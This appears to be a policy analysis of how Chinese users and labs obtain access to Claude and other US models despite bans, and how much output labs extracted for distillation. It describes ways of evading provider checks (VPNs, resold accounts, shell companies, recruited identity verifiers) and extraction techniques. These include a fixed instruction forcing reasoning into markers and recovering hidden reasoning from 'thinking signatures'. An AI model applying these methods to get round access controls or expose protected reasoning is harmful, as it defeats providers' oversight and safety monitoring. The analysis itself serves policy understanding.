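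Commerce can blacklist a lab under existing law by adding it to the Entity List. It needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the lab threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that the evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this standard. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, Commerce had listed no company over distillation.

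Commerce has also put companies on its export blacklist for reasons other than distillation. It listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. On 24 November 2026 it listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the data-centre firm Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes the November listings to a suspected risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to China.

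*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China's foreign ministry responded by urging the United States to stop politicising trade and technology, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which also quoted an expert who called the reported delay a positive signal for relations.

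Adding a lab to the Entity List would hurt it mostly by restricting its supply of hardware. The list restricts exports, and under the older BIS opinions an answer from an API is not an export. A US developer could therefore sell answers to a listed lab without breaking the export rules, unless Commerce revived the theory behind the June order. Zhipu had been on the list for 20 months when the three US security agencies accused it of distillation. Subsidiaries also weaken the list's restrictions. Just Security cites the risk-intelligence firm Kharon, which found that listed Chinese companies had set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS had written a rule to extend restrictions automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but the administration suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

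Full blocking sanctions would come closer to a legal access ban. They generally forbid Americans to deal with the target, including selling it services, and they also cover companies that the target at least half owns. Just Security recommends them only as a last resort, after trade blacklisting and narrower sanctions, because China could retaliate by cutting off exports of critical minerals. Sanctions might also face a court challenge. The law that authorises them protects the exchange of "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, according to Harvard Law Review.

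### China's own restrictions

The Chinese government also restricts public access to American models. Its internet filters block ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China anyway. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required providers whose services can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require content to uphold "core socialist values". If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other agencies block it.

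The *Interim Measures* apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including API access. A transfer station that sells Claude to Chinese customers therefore appears to fall under them, even though it did not build the model. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A lab that collects Claude's answers on its own servers seems to fit the exemption, although it may break other Chinese rules, such as those on connecting to foreign networks.

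Both governments thus have reasons to stop transfer stations. Washington worries that a model's answers transfer its capabilities abroad, and that those capabilities might have military uses. Beijing wants to control what its public can read and which foreign software runs on Chinese computers. The concern about foreign software was behind its July 2026 warning about Claude Code.

Fudan University attributes the American measures partly to commercial anxiety and, like China's Ministry of Commerce, complains of a double standard. Its evidence includes Alpaca and Vicuna, two American university models trained on data from OpenAI's models. Its other main example is Cursor, an American coding tool that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weaker because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Cursor did not have to extract anything through an API. Fudan University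 expects the American measures to hurt Chinese labs at first, by raising the cost of late-stage training and leaving them short of high-quality synthetic data, but to push Chinese developers towards more innovation of their own in the longer run.

Beijing has little reason to prevent its labs from learning from American models in private. Chinese censors object to a student asking ChatGPT about Chinese politics, but those answers don't help a lab distill a model. The American measures are meant to stop labs from storing outputs that do, such as a million of Claude's coding answers, and the *Interim Measures* largely don't restrict this.

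## Checking how the bans are enforced and evaded

Since neither government does much to stop Chinese labs from using US models in private, enforcement falls mostly to the companies that sell access. Anthropic has the strictest rules and appears to check hardest, so most of the evidence concerns Claude. Every provider has to work out who and where a user is from an account, a payment and a stream of requests.

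### What each check can establish

The simplest check is to locate the internet address a request comes from. But if an engineer in Hangzhou uses a virtual private network (VPN), the AI provider sees the address of the VPN's server, perhaps in Singapore. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), a study of the resale market by an Oxford China Policy Lab researcher, notes that Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026. Disguised Chinese traffic could be part of the reason, but so could Singapore's many software firms and regional head offices.

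Besides a foreign phone number, a new user needs an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, according to Qian. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also blocks payments from Chinese banks. These requirements will deter casual users, but they establish only that someone has obtained a foreign number and card, and people sell both. They can also exclude permitted customers, such as a Chinese student in Singapore whose only card is from a bank in Shanghai.

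In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside firm, Persona, runs the check and keeps the images, and Anthropic uses the check only "for a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. A match establishes that a real person with a real document sat in front of a camera, but not where that person lives or who will use the account later.

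Qian describes agents who recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks for resellers. The account rests on informal conversations and desk research, so it is better evidence that the method exists than that it is common. A similar trade arose earlier around Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises. Dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Many users in China never face the identity check. Qian reports using Claude from the mainland through a VPN without triggering it.

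Ownership is harder to check than identity. Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address, business registration number and the ID of the person applying. Its public instructions don't mention owners. The Singapore software firm that a Shenzhen company controls through a Dubai holding company could answer these questions truthfully and pass. Anthropic may look up shareholders in company registers, but a register entry for this firm might show only the Dubai company.

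Providers also look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic's Clio system finds patterns across many conversations, and Qian mentions one success, a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. This detection doesn't depend on what customers declare, so a lab that sends 100,000 variants of one question leaves a pattern whatever cards and passports it used to open the accounts. But by the time a pattern is detectable, the lab already has some of the answers. A lab can also spread its questions thinly over many accounts, as with the network of more than 20,000 that Anthropic reported in February 2026. So this check does more to limit how much a lab can collect than to keep it out.

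Sharing information between providers should help when a lab banned by one turns to another. It matters even more for sales through cloud companies, where Microsoft or Amazon, rather than Anthropic, signs up the customer. Anthropic told the Financial Times in July that it was working "alongside our partners" to find and ban accounts, The News International reports. In that statement, Anthropic didn't name the partners or describe what they exchange. Outsiders can't tell whether a company banned by Anthropic can still buy Claude through a cloud company.

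### The hidden check in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic can use it to collect signals that a server would not ordinarily receive. 新智元's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, credits the security researcher Adnane Khan with finding that Anthropic had done this. From version 2.1.91, released in April 2026, the program contained an undisclosed test that ran when a user had set Claude Code to send requests somewhere other than Anthropic's servers, as customers of transfer stations do.

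The test read the computer's time zone. If it was one Anthropic was looking for, the program altered the date line in every request. It changed the hyphens in the date to slashes and replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with a different character that looks the same. A person would not notice the change, but Anthropic's servers could read it as a flag.

This gets around the main weakness of address checks. A transfer station replaces the user's internet address with its own, but it normally passes on the text of the request, which contained the flag. If a flagged request arrived from a server in Frankfurt, Anthropic would have reason to suspect that the user was in China and that the account belonged to a reseller. It would not have proof, because anyone can change their time zone setting, and an engineer who moves from Shenzhen to Singapore has no need to change it, since both cities keep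 the same time. The method also depended on secrecy, since a reseller who knew about the flag could remove it.

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic confirmed the check and called it an experiment from March to stop account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. 新智元 reports that Anthropic promised to remove it in the next version. The Decoder reports that the check could flag users linked to a Chinese lab as well as users in China. A time zone can't reveal a user's employer, so the check presumably used other signals too.

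Anthropic had a practical excuse for keeping the check secret, because announcing it would have made it ineffective. But developers let Claude Code access their files and run commands, and they had reason to object that Anthropic was using it to collect evidence about them. The discovery also gave Chinese companies and officials a security argument against Claude. Alibaba ordered its employees to uninstall Claude Code and Anthropic's models from 10 July. Anthropic had accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation shortly before, so security may not have been the only motive. The order also suggests that many Alibaba employees had been using Claude ten months after Anthropic barred the company.

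### How Ant and ByteDance staff used Claude

Early in July 2026 the Financial Times reported how employees of Ant Financial, the payments group affiliated with Alibaba, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were getting access to Claude. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which excerpts the story, says Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts that they reached through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. Five ByteDance employees said the company had introduced a scheme in 2026 that let engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses. The engineers connected by VPN.

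The two arrangements evade different checks. Ant's Singapore entity is a real company in a supported country and can presumably supply a genuine address and a local payment method. Only Anthropic's ownership rule excludes it, so only an ownership check would catch it. At ByteDance, the customer is an individual engineer, whom the ownership rule doesn't clearly cover. The engineer breaks the location rule by using Claude in China, and Anthropic has to detect this one subscription at a time.

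The Financial Times story includes the statement that ByteDance "does not facilitate access to Claude". This is hard to reconcile with the company paying for that access, unless the statement means only that ByteDance does not supply accounts or connections itself.

Other companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Free Press Journal reports that all these arrangements break Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law.

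The findings show that a barred company of this size could give staff access to Claude without using the black market. They concern engineers using Claude as a tool, and don't show that Ant or ByteDance trained a model on Claude's answers. The sources are unnamed, but accounts from five employees are fairly good evidence of a company's expenses policy.

Anthropic responded by restating its ban and stepping up detection, particularly of transfer stations. 新智元 reports that from late June many users lost personal and team accounts without warning, that Anthropic refused refunds to those who had paid it directly, and that appeals seldom succeeded. The article is hostile to Anthropic, but its account of sudden bans is consistent with *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, a June WIRED report which found that users frequently complained of suspensions despite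 taking precautions. WIRED also found that Anthropic's safeguards had "often failed". Keeping access to ChatGPT was easier, and people in China could generally use it with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international means of payment. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek employees used third-party routers to hide their location, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*.

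### Transfer stations

A developer without an employer like Ant is more likely to use a reseller, known as a transfer station. The customer pays in yuan by WeChat or Alipay and sends requests to the reseller's server abroad. The reseller forwards them to Anthropic through one of its own accounts and sends back the answers. The customer doesn't need a foreign card or a VPN.

Few operators run the whole business. Qian describes some traders who specialise in opening or acquiring accounts and others who supply phone numbers and payment cards. The transfer station buys from them and sells to the public and to smaller resellers. If Anthropic bans an account, the operator replaces it from stock, and Qian says a new proxy can be running within hours. The software is free, and the two common programs are legitimate open-source products for spreading requests over several accounts, according to Willison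 (2026), a software developer who summarised Matt Lenhard's investigation of the trade.

Customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies. 新智元 says the largest companies rarely use transfer stations because they fear leaking source code and business plans to the operator, who can read everything that passes through. That is a good reason for ByteDance to keep its engineers off them, but it matters less to a lab that only wants training data, because it can send generic questions, such as how to find the largest sum in a list, that reveal no secrets.

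The resale trade was still flourishing in October 2026. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other US models. Later accounts, including IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), repeat this count without saying that it came from one occupant of the building. IANS, an Indian news agency relaying a South Korean newspaper, also reports tens of thousands of resellers nationwide but gives no basis for the number.

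As checks tightened, according to these reports, resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, and signed enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud. A shell company has the legal name, address and registration number that Anthropic asks organisations for. In late November, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) described resellers advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram.

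### Why the price is low

Chinese buyers pay much less than the official price for Claude, whereas one would expect them to pay more if the bans had made it scarce. Qian reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent, with a usual rate of 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is 14 cents, or 86 per cent off. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) gives the same range, but Okta, an identity-security company, has cited Qian's article elsewhere, so its figure may not be independent.

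Anthropic's own pricing is part of the explanation. A Max subscription with a generous allowance costs $200 a month, and the same tokens cost far more through the API. Resellers divide one subscription among several customers. The subscription costs the reseller about 1,400 yuan, so if it charges 1 yuan for tokens with an official price of $1, it breaks even after selling $1,400 worth. If its customers use $2,000 worth in a month, the reseller makes 600 yuan without having stolen anything. If Anthropic bans the account after $1,000 worth, with no refund, the reseller loses 400 yuan. Profit in this part of the trade therefore depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic finds the accounts, even if it always finds them eventually.

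Resellers also have cheaper sources of access. Qian lists the $5 of free credit given to new API accounts, which resellers open in bulk, and unused quota bought from other people. Willison adds stolen credit cards, payments that the reseller reverses after using the tokens, and companies' customer-service chatbots that give outsiders free access to the model behind them. Criminals also take over paying customers' accounts. Okta describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for unauthorised use, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Qian couldn't establish what share of the supply comes from fraud.

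One advertised package was so cheap that fraud or deception seems likely. In *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, skybrian quotes Lenhard's example of $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Lenhard gives the ratio as roughly $0.13 to $1, but the $0.13 appears to be 0.13 yuan. The package cost about $61, or less than 2 cents per dollar of credit. To break even at that price, a reseller would have to get about $11,000 worth of tokens out of a $200 subscription. Supplying the package from free credits would take 667 new accounts.

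The reseller may also make money from its logs, because it can keep a copy of every question and answer. Records of a programmer working through a real problem with Claude, including the corrections, would make good training data. According to Qian, several Chinese developers say that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their profit from the logs.

It is unclear whether they are right. Qian calls the systematic sale of logs unverified, yet concludes that users' data "demonstrably" reaches other buyers. Qian's strongest evidence is that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts several collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear origin. Lawfare, a national-security law site, presents log sales to Chinese model makers as an established part of the trade, which goes further than Qian's evidence.

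This evidence doesn't show whether the bans raise the price of using Claude in China. Finding out would require comparing the price of a shared or stolen Claude account there with the price of a similar account in a country where Claude is legal. If a dollar's worth of tokens cost 14 cents in China and 10 cents in Malaysia, the ban would be adding 40 per cent, but comparing the Chinese price with the official one wouldn't show that. No source here compares prices between countries in this way.

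### What the buyer receives

A discount also means little if the reseller supplies a different model. When a customer selects Claude Opus, the reseller can send the request to a cheaper Claude model or to a Chinese one such as GLM or Qwen.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested for this. The researchers identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and between September and December 2025 they tested eight models from each of three resellers. The measurements cover only those three, although Qian and others describe the study as an audit of 17 proxies. The most striking result was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 83.82 per cent on questions from the US medical licensing exam through Google's own API and about 37.00 per cent through the resellers.

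The team's other test suggests that the resellers had not swapped the model. The researchers sent each service a set of probing questions and compared the replies with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. All three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers used the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The result is as bad as a swap for a customer with a medical question, and it may be worse for a lab that wants reasoning traces.

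Swaps do seem to happen elsewhere in the sample. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed the fingerprint test, which was 96 per cent accurate on services whose real model the team knew. The fingerprints of two resellers' GPT-5 most closely matched a small open-weight GLM model. But these services scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, much better than expected from a model that small, so the test may have misidentified the substitute. The team did not test Claude.

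In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 25 difficult questions per model, five times each, to 20 resellers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and compared the answers with those from the official services. Seven of the ten cheap resellers differed noticeably from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about 7 per cent of the time, so the link between price and quality is likely but not certain. Zhang and colleagues found no such link in their smaller sample.

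The cheap resellers varied widely. One answered 41 per cent of the Opus questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly. Another scored 96 per cent, compared with the official service's 98 per cent, so a discounted service may still provide the real model. Passing the test doesn't prove that it does, however. When the team simulated a reseller that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, their test detected the substitution only 4 per cent of the time. The team chose English-language sites and sent every request from the United States, so the results may not apply to resellers that serve China.

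Some resellers also inflate the bill. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API counted for the same request, and account balances confirmed that at least one charged for the extra. Suppose a reseller offers 80 per cent off and adds 4,200 tokens to a request of 1,000. The customer pays a fifth of the official price for 5,200 input tokens, which is slightly more than the full official price for the original 1,000.

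### Do the bans work if the resale trade thrives?

The bans arguably impose a real burden on people and labs in China. People there who want Claude risk losing their accounts and their money, hand their work to strangers, and often can't tell which model they are using. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote. A lab that buys training data from resellers has to test it first, because answers sold as Claude's may come from GLM.

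Qian draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that each new check has created businesses that help users evade it and has left the provider knowing less about its users. The provider sees the reseller's address and account instead of theirs, which weakens safety monitoring as well as the ban. If someone asks for help with a weapon through a reseller, Anthropic can close the reseller's account, but that person can continue through another reseller.

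The bans are not the only cause of this trade, however. Willison notes that many buyers just want cheap tokens. The resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested also sold DeepSeek's models, which no US ban stops people in China from using, and Wu and colleagues found discounted access to Claude on sale to customers in the United States. Shared subscriptions and stolen cards would support a black market even if Anthropic sold Claude in China, though it would probably be smaller, since some customers would rather pay Anthropic directly than trust a reseller.

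The results of the July crackdown so far support Qian's reading over the other. In spring 2026, Qian found Claude tokens at as little as 10 per cent of the official price. In October, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* (안, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column, still put the price at 10 per cent. If Anthropic had seriously reduced supply, the price should have risen. But resellers can also respond to higher costs by delivering a worse model at the old price, and nobody has run the same quality test on Chinese transfer stations before and after July.

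The logs are the part of Qian's case that raises the most concern about distillation. A developer in Shanghai who could buy Claude directly would leave a record with Anthropic, but one who uses a transfer station leaves a copy with an operator who can sell it. A lab that buys the copy doesn't have to open an account or pass any checks. If such sales are common, the ban on ordinary users helps supply data to the labs it is meant to exclude.

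## Estimating how much model output Chinese labs obtained

Qian could not confirm that Chinese labs buy resellers' logs, but Anthropic later reported a case. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for face recognition, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude and used them for distillation. Anthropic gave no number for these purchases and probably has none, because the exchanges would have looked like ordinary customers' work when they took place. Most of what outsiders know about how much output the labs obtained comes from Anthropic's published counts, which cover exchanges it traced to a lab's own requests.

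### Anthropic's count of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three labs of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek.

The labs sought different capabilities. DeepSeek's requests covered reasoning tasks and grading against checklists. It also had Claude rewrite answers about dissidents and party leaders to pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot sought skills in coding, data analysis, computer vision and acting as an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. It later tried to obtain Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents and tool use.

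Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This suggests that one program was sending the requests and an engineer only had to change the model's name in it. But a company whose programmers all use Claude through a shared internal tool could switch just as fast, so the speed does not prove distillation.

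Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence, using internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. For DeepSeek, those details led to specific researchers, and for Moonshot they matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic cited technical indicators and a match between the timing of the requests and the company's public product plans, but did not link the requests to specific people. The published evidence is therefore least specific for MiniMax, which had the largest count, about four-fifths of the total.

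Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records or say when the campaigns began and ended, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges took a week or a year. The number is small by the standards of the field. A coding agent that makes 50 requests for each of 500 test problems would produce 150,000 exchanges in six runs of the test. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, judged DeepSeek's numbers very small and thought the exchanges probably served to start off an internal model or run a minor training experiment.

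### OpenAI's memo

OpenAI had made its own accusation eleven days earlier, in its memo to the House Select Committee on China. In the memo, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of US models automatically, according to Just Security. OpenAI also described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, Taipei Times reported. OpenAI and Microsoft had already claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute.

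FDD's account of the memo gives no number of exchanges, accounts or tokens, so the memo supports the claim that DeepSeek collected outputs from US models but doesn't help estimate how many. It is useful mainly because OpenAI has its own logs, separate from Anthropic's. However, the two companies' claims are not fully independent, because the companies share information about distillation and both compete with DeepSeek.

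CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a think-tank paper that favours sanctions, cites Google's report of a single campaign to extract reasoning traces using over 100,000 prompts. Google did not say who was behind the campaign, so the prompts can't be counted in a total for Chinese labs.

### Two counts for Alibaba

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a much larger campaign. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report on the letter, operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day.

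Alibaba did not respond to Reuters or to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation is a common technique for making models smaller. He questioned Anthropic's motives but did not dispute the number.

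In September Anthropic raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It said each request carried the same added instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text markers before answering. A program could then extract the reasoning for use as training data. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The fixed instruction is better evidence of distillation than the volume, because a programmer who only wants a bug fixed would have no reason to add it.

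The June and September counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Alibaba kept up the June letter's average rate from 1 May to 5 June, it made about 23 million exchanges in those 36 days. The other 128 million would fall in the 56 days to the end of July, at about 2.3 million a day. Alibaba may have more than tripled its daily rate after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic may have rechecked May's traffic with better tools and traced more of it to Alibaba. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and the account numbers don't show which explanation is right. The June letter reports almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report gives a first pool of nearly 5,000, a second pool of unstated size, and more than 3,500 accounts in use at the peak.

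Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a phone maker that develops AI models. When several labs share a reseller's accounts, Anthropic can't identify the lab from the account alone and has to attribute each exchange by its content or timing.

### Customers who got Claude instead of Kimi

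In the September report, Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded some requests from Kimi's customers to Claude. A customer who asked Kimi to fix a program could get Claude's fix under Kimi's name, and Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

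This arrangement gives a lab a strong model's answers to real problems from paying users, rather than to invented questions. The requests were also hard to spot because they were spread across so many accounts that each averaged fewer than six a day, about what a casual user might send.

Moonshot also found a way to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, according to Anthropic. Claude's API returns a "thinking signature" instead of the raw reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can look up from the signature if the conversation continues. Moonshot saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. A trace obtained this way is more useful for distillation than a reconstruction of the reasoning.

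The forwarded requests were probably a small part of what Moonshot collected. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. If Moonshot had forwarded 30,000 requests a day for all three months, the total would be 2.8 million, or 12 per cent of those exchanges. But the ten days may not have been typical.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the requests came from Kimi's customers, but it does describe what some of them contained. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, submitted surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. If Anthropic is right, the kind of user its ban most aims to exclude was using Claude without knowing it. Outsiders could have checked for forwarding while it was going on, with the fingerprinting that researchers have used on resellers.

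Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in late July Moonshot rejected the Trump administration's claim that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and credited its own innovations. Moonshot issued this denial before Anthropic published the forwarding allegation, which is a separate charge.

Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of the same practice, saying it picked out customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code with a DeepSeek model and sent some of their requests to Claude. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in 14 days of July, about 80 times its whole February figure. Lambert's remark about very small numbers was fair in February but no longer fits Anthropic's figures.

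The table lists the counts Anthropic has published for each lab. For the daily averages, "between May and July" is assumed to mean all three months.

| Lab | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Not stated | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
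| Alibaba | June 2026 | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

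The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, not including SenseTime or MiniMax's more recent activity. Anthropic says MiniMax has set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that the reseller exists to collect customers' exchanges.

### From exchanges to tokens

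A count of exchanges is a poor measure of how much text a lab obtained, because an exchange can be a one-line question with a one-line answer or a request to repair a large program. A token count would be better, but Anthropic has not published one, so estimating it requires assuming an average length per exchange.

Sixteen million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens each (roughly 750 English words), or 80 billion at 5,000 each. Records of ordinary use suggest the higher figure is more likely. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that the average combined length of a request and its answer grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. It also found that programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, and most of the February exchanges were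 MiniMax's coding work.

CNAS cites a still higher estimate from Nathan Lambert, who put the 16 million exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 5,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (three labs, February) | 16 billion | 80 billion | 400 billion |
| 151 million (Alibaba, May–July) | 151 billion | 755 billion | 3.8 trillion |
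| 190 million (five labs, September) | 190 billion | 950 billion | 4.8 trillion |

The assumption about length changes the estimate 25-fold, compared with 12-fold for the growth in Anthropic's counts between February and September. Every figure in the table is compatible with the "billions of tokens" in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory.

These totals also include the questions, which the lab already had. Questions inflate the totals most for coding agents, because a model's API keeps no memory between requests and the agent has to send the whole session again each time. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests to fix a program. Each request adds 500 tokens of new material, such as an error message, and Claude answers with 500 tokens. The last request contains 19,500 tokens. Over the session, Claude reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000. The average exchange is therefore 10,500 tokens long, which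 is within Lambert's range, but Claude wrote less than a twentieth of it. If all 16 million exchanges were like this, they would total 168 billion tokens, of which Claude would have written only 8 billion.

Alibaba's exchanges probably had a much higher proportion of new text, because the instruction Alibaba added made Claude write out its reasoning every time. Nobody outside the two companies knows the average length, but at 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per exchange, 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens written by Claude.

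CNAS compares the February total with the data DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS overstates the difference when it concludes that the extracted text, even divided among the three labs, would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is about one order of magnitude. The labs also took unequal shares. Even at 25,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's set. The comparison fits MiniMax in February, or Alibaba in the summer, much better.

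### What Chinese documents add

Chinese researchers have described some of this work themselves. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation. Reuters then published a review of more than 80 papers and patents, which Aaj TV carried on 1 August. The two reviews draw largely on the same evidence, since Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers Reuters covered. Reuters checked those papers and found about two dozen more cases.

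Several papers name a US model and describe how researchers used it. Unit 96941 of the Chinese army wanted a model to summarise military software but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write summaries of code, then used those summaries to train a domestic model that could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a system that classifies social media posts. Cheung describes a team at Xidian University that worked with a paramilitary police laboratory. The team collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

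Other papers in the reviews have less to do with US models. Reuters includes a study from the National University of Defence Technology that used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, but does not identify a US model as the teacher. Cheung cites a paper on planting hidden flaws in federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The attack uses a form of distillation, but the paper is not about extracting answers from a model such as Claude or GPT. The figure of 80 is therefore not a count of military projects that trained on American outputs. Cheung also seems to have mixed up some references. The one for the Claude 3 Haiku project leads to a paper on prompt injection, while a paper on text classification that fits the project is cited for a different claim.

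The second Reuters review, in November, was broader, covering more than 300 documents that included company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers as well as research, according to AsiaOne. It describes the Shanghai project that collected about 5,000 answers from o1, and an Alibaba paper from April 2025 in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model. Reuters also found companies building software to automate distillation and workers who specialise in preparing the data. The software and specialist workers are stronger evidence of routine industrial use than an academic paper, which may describe a single experiment.

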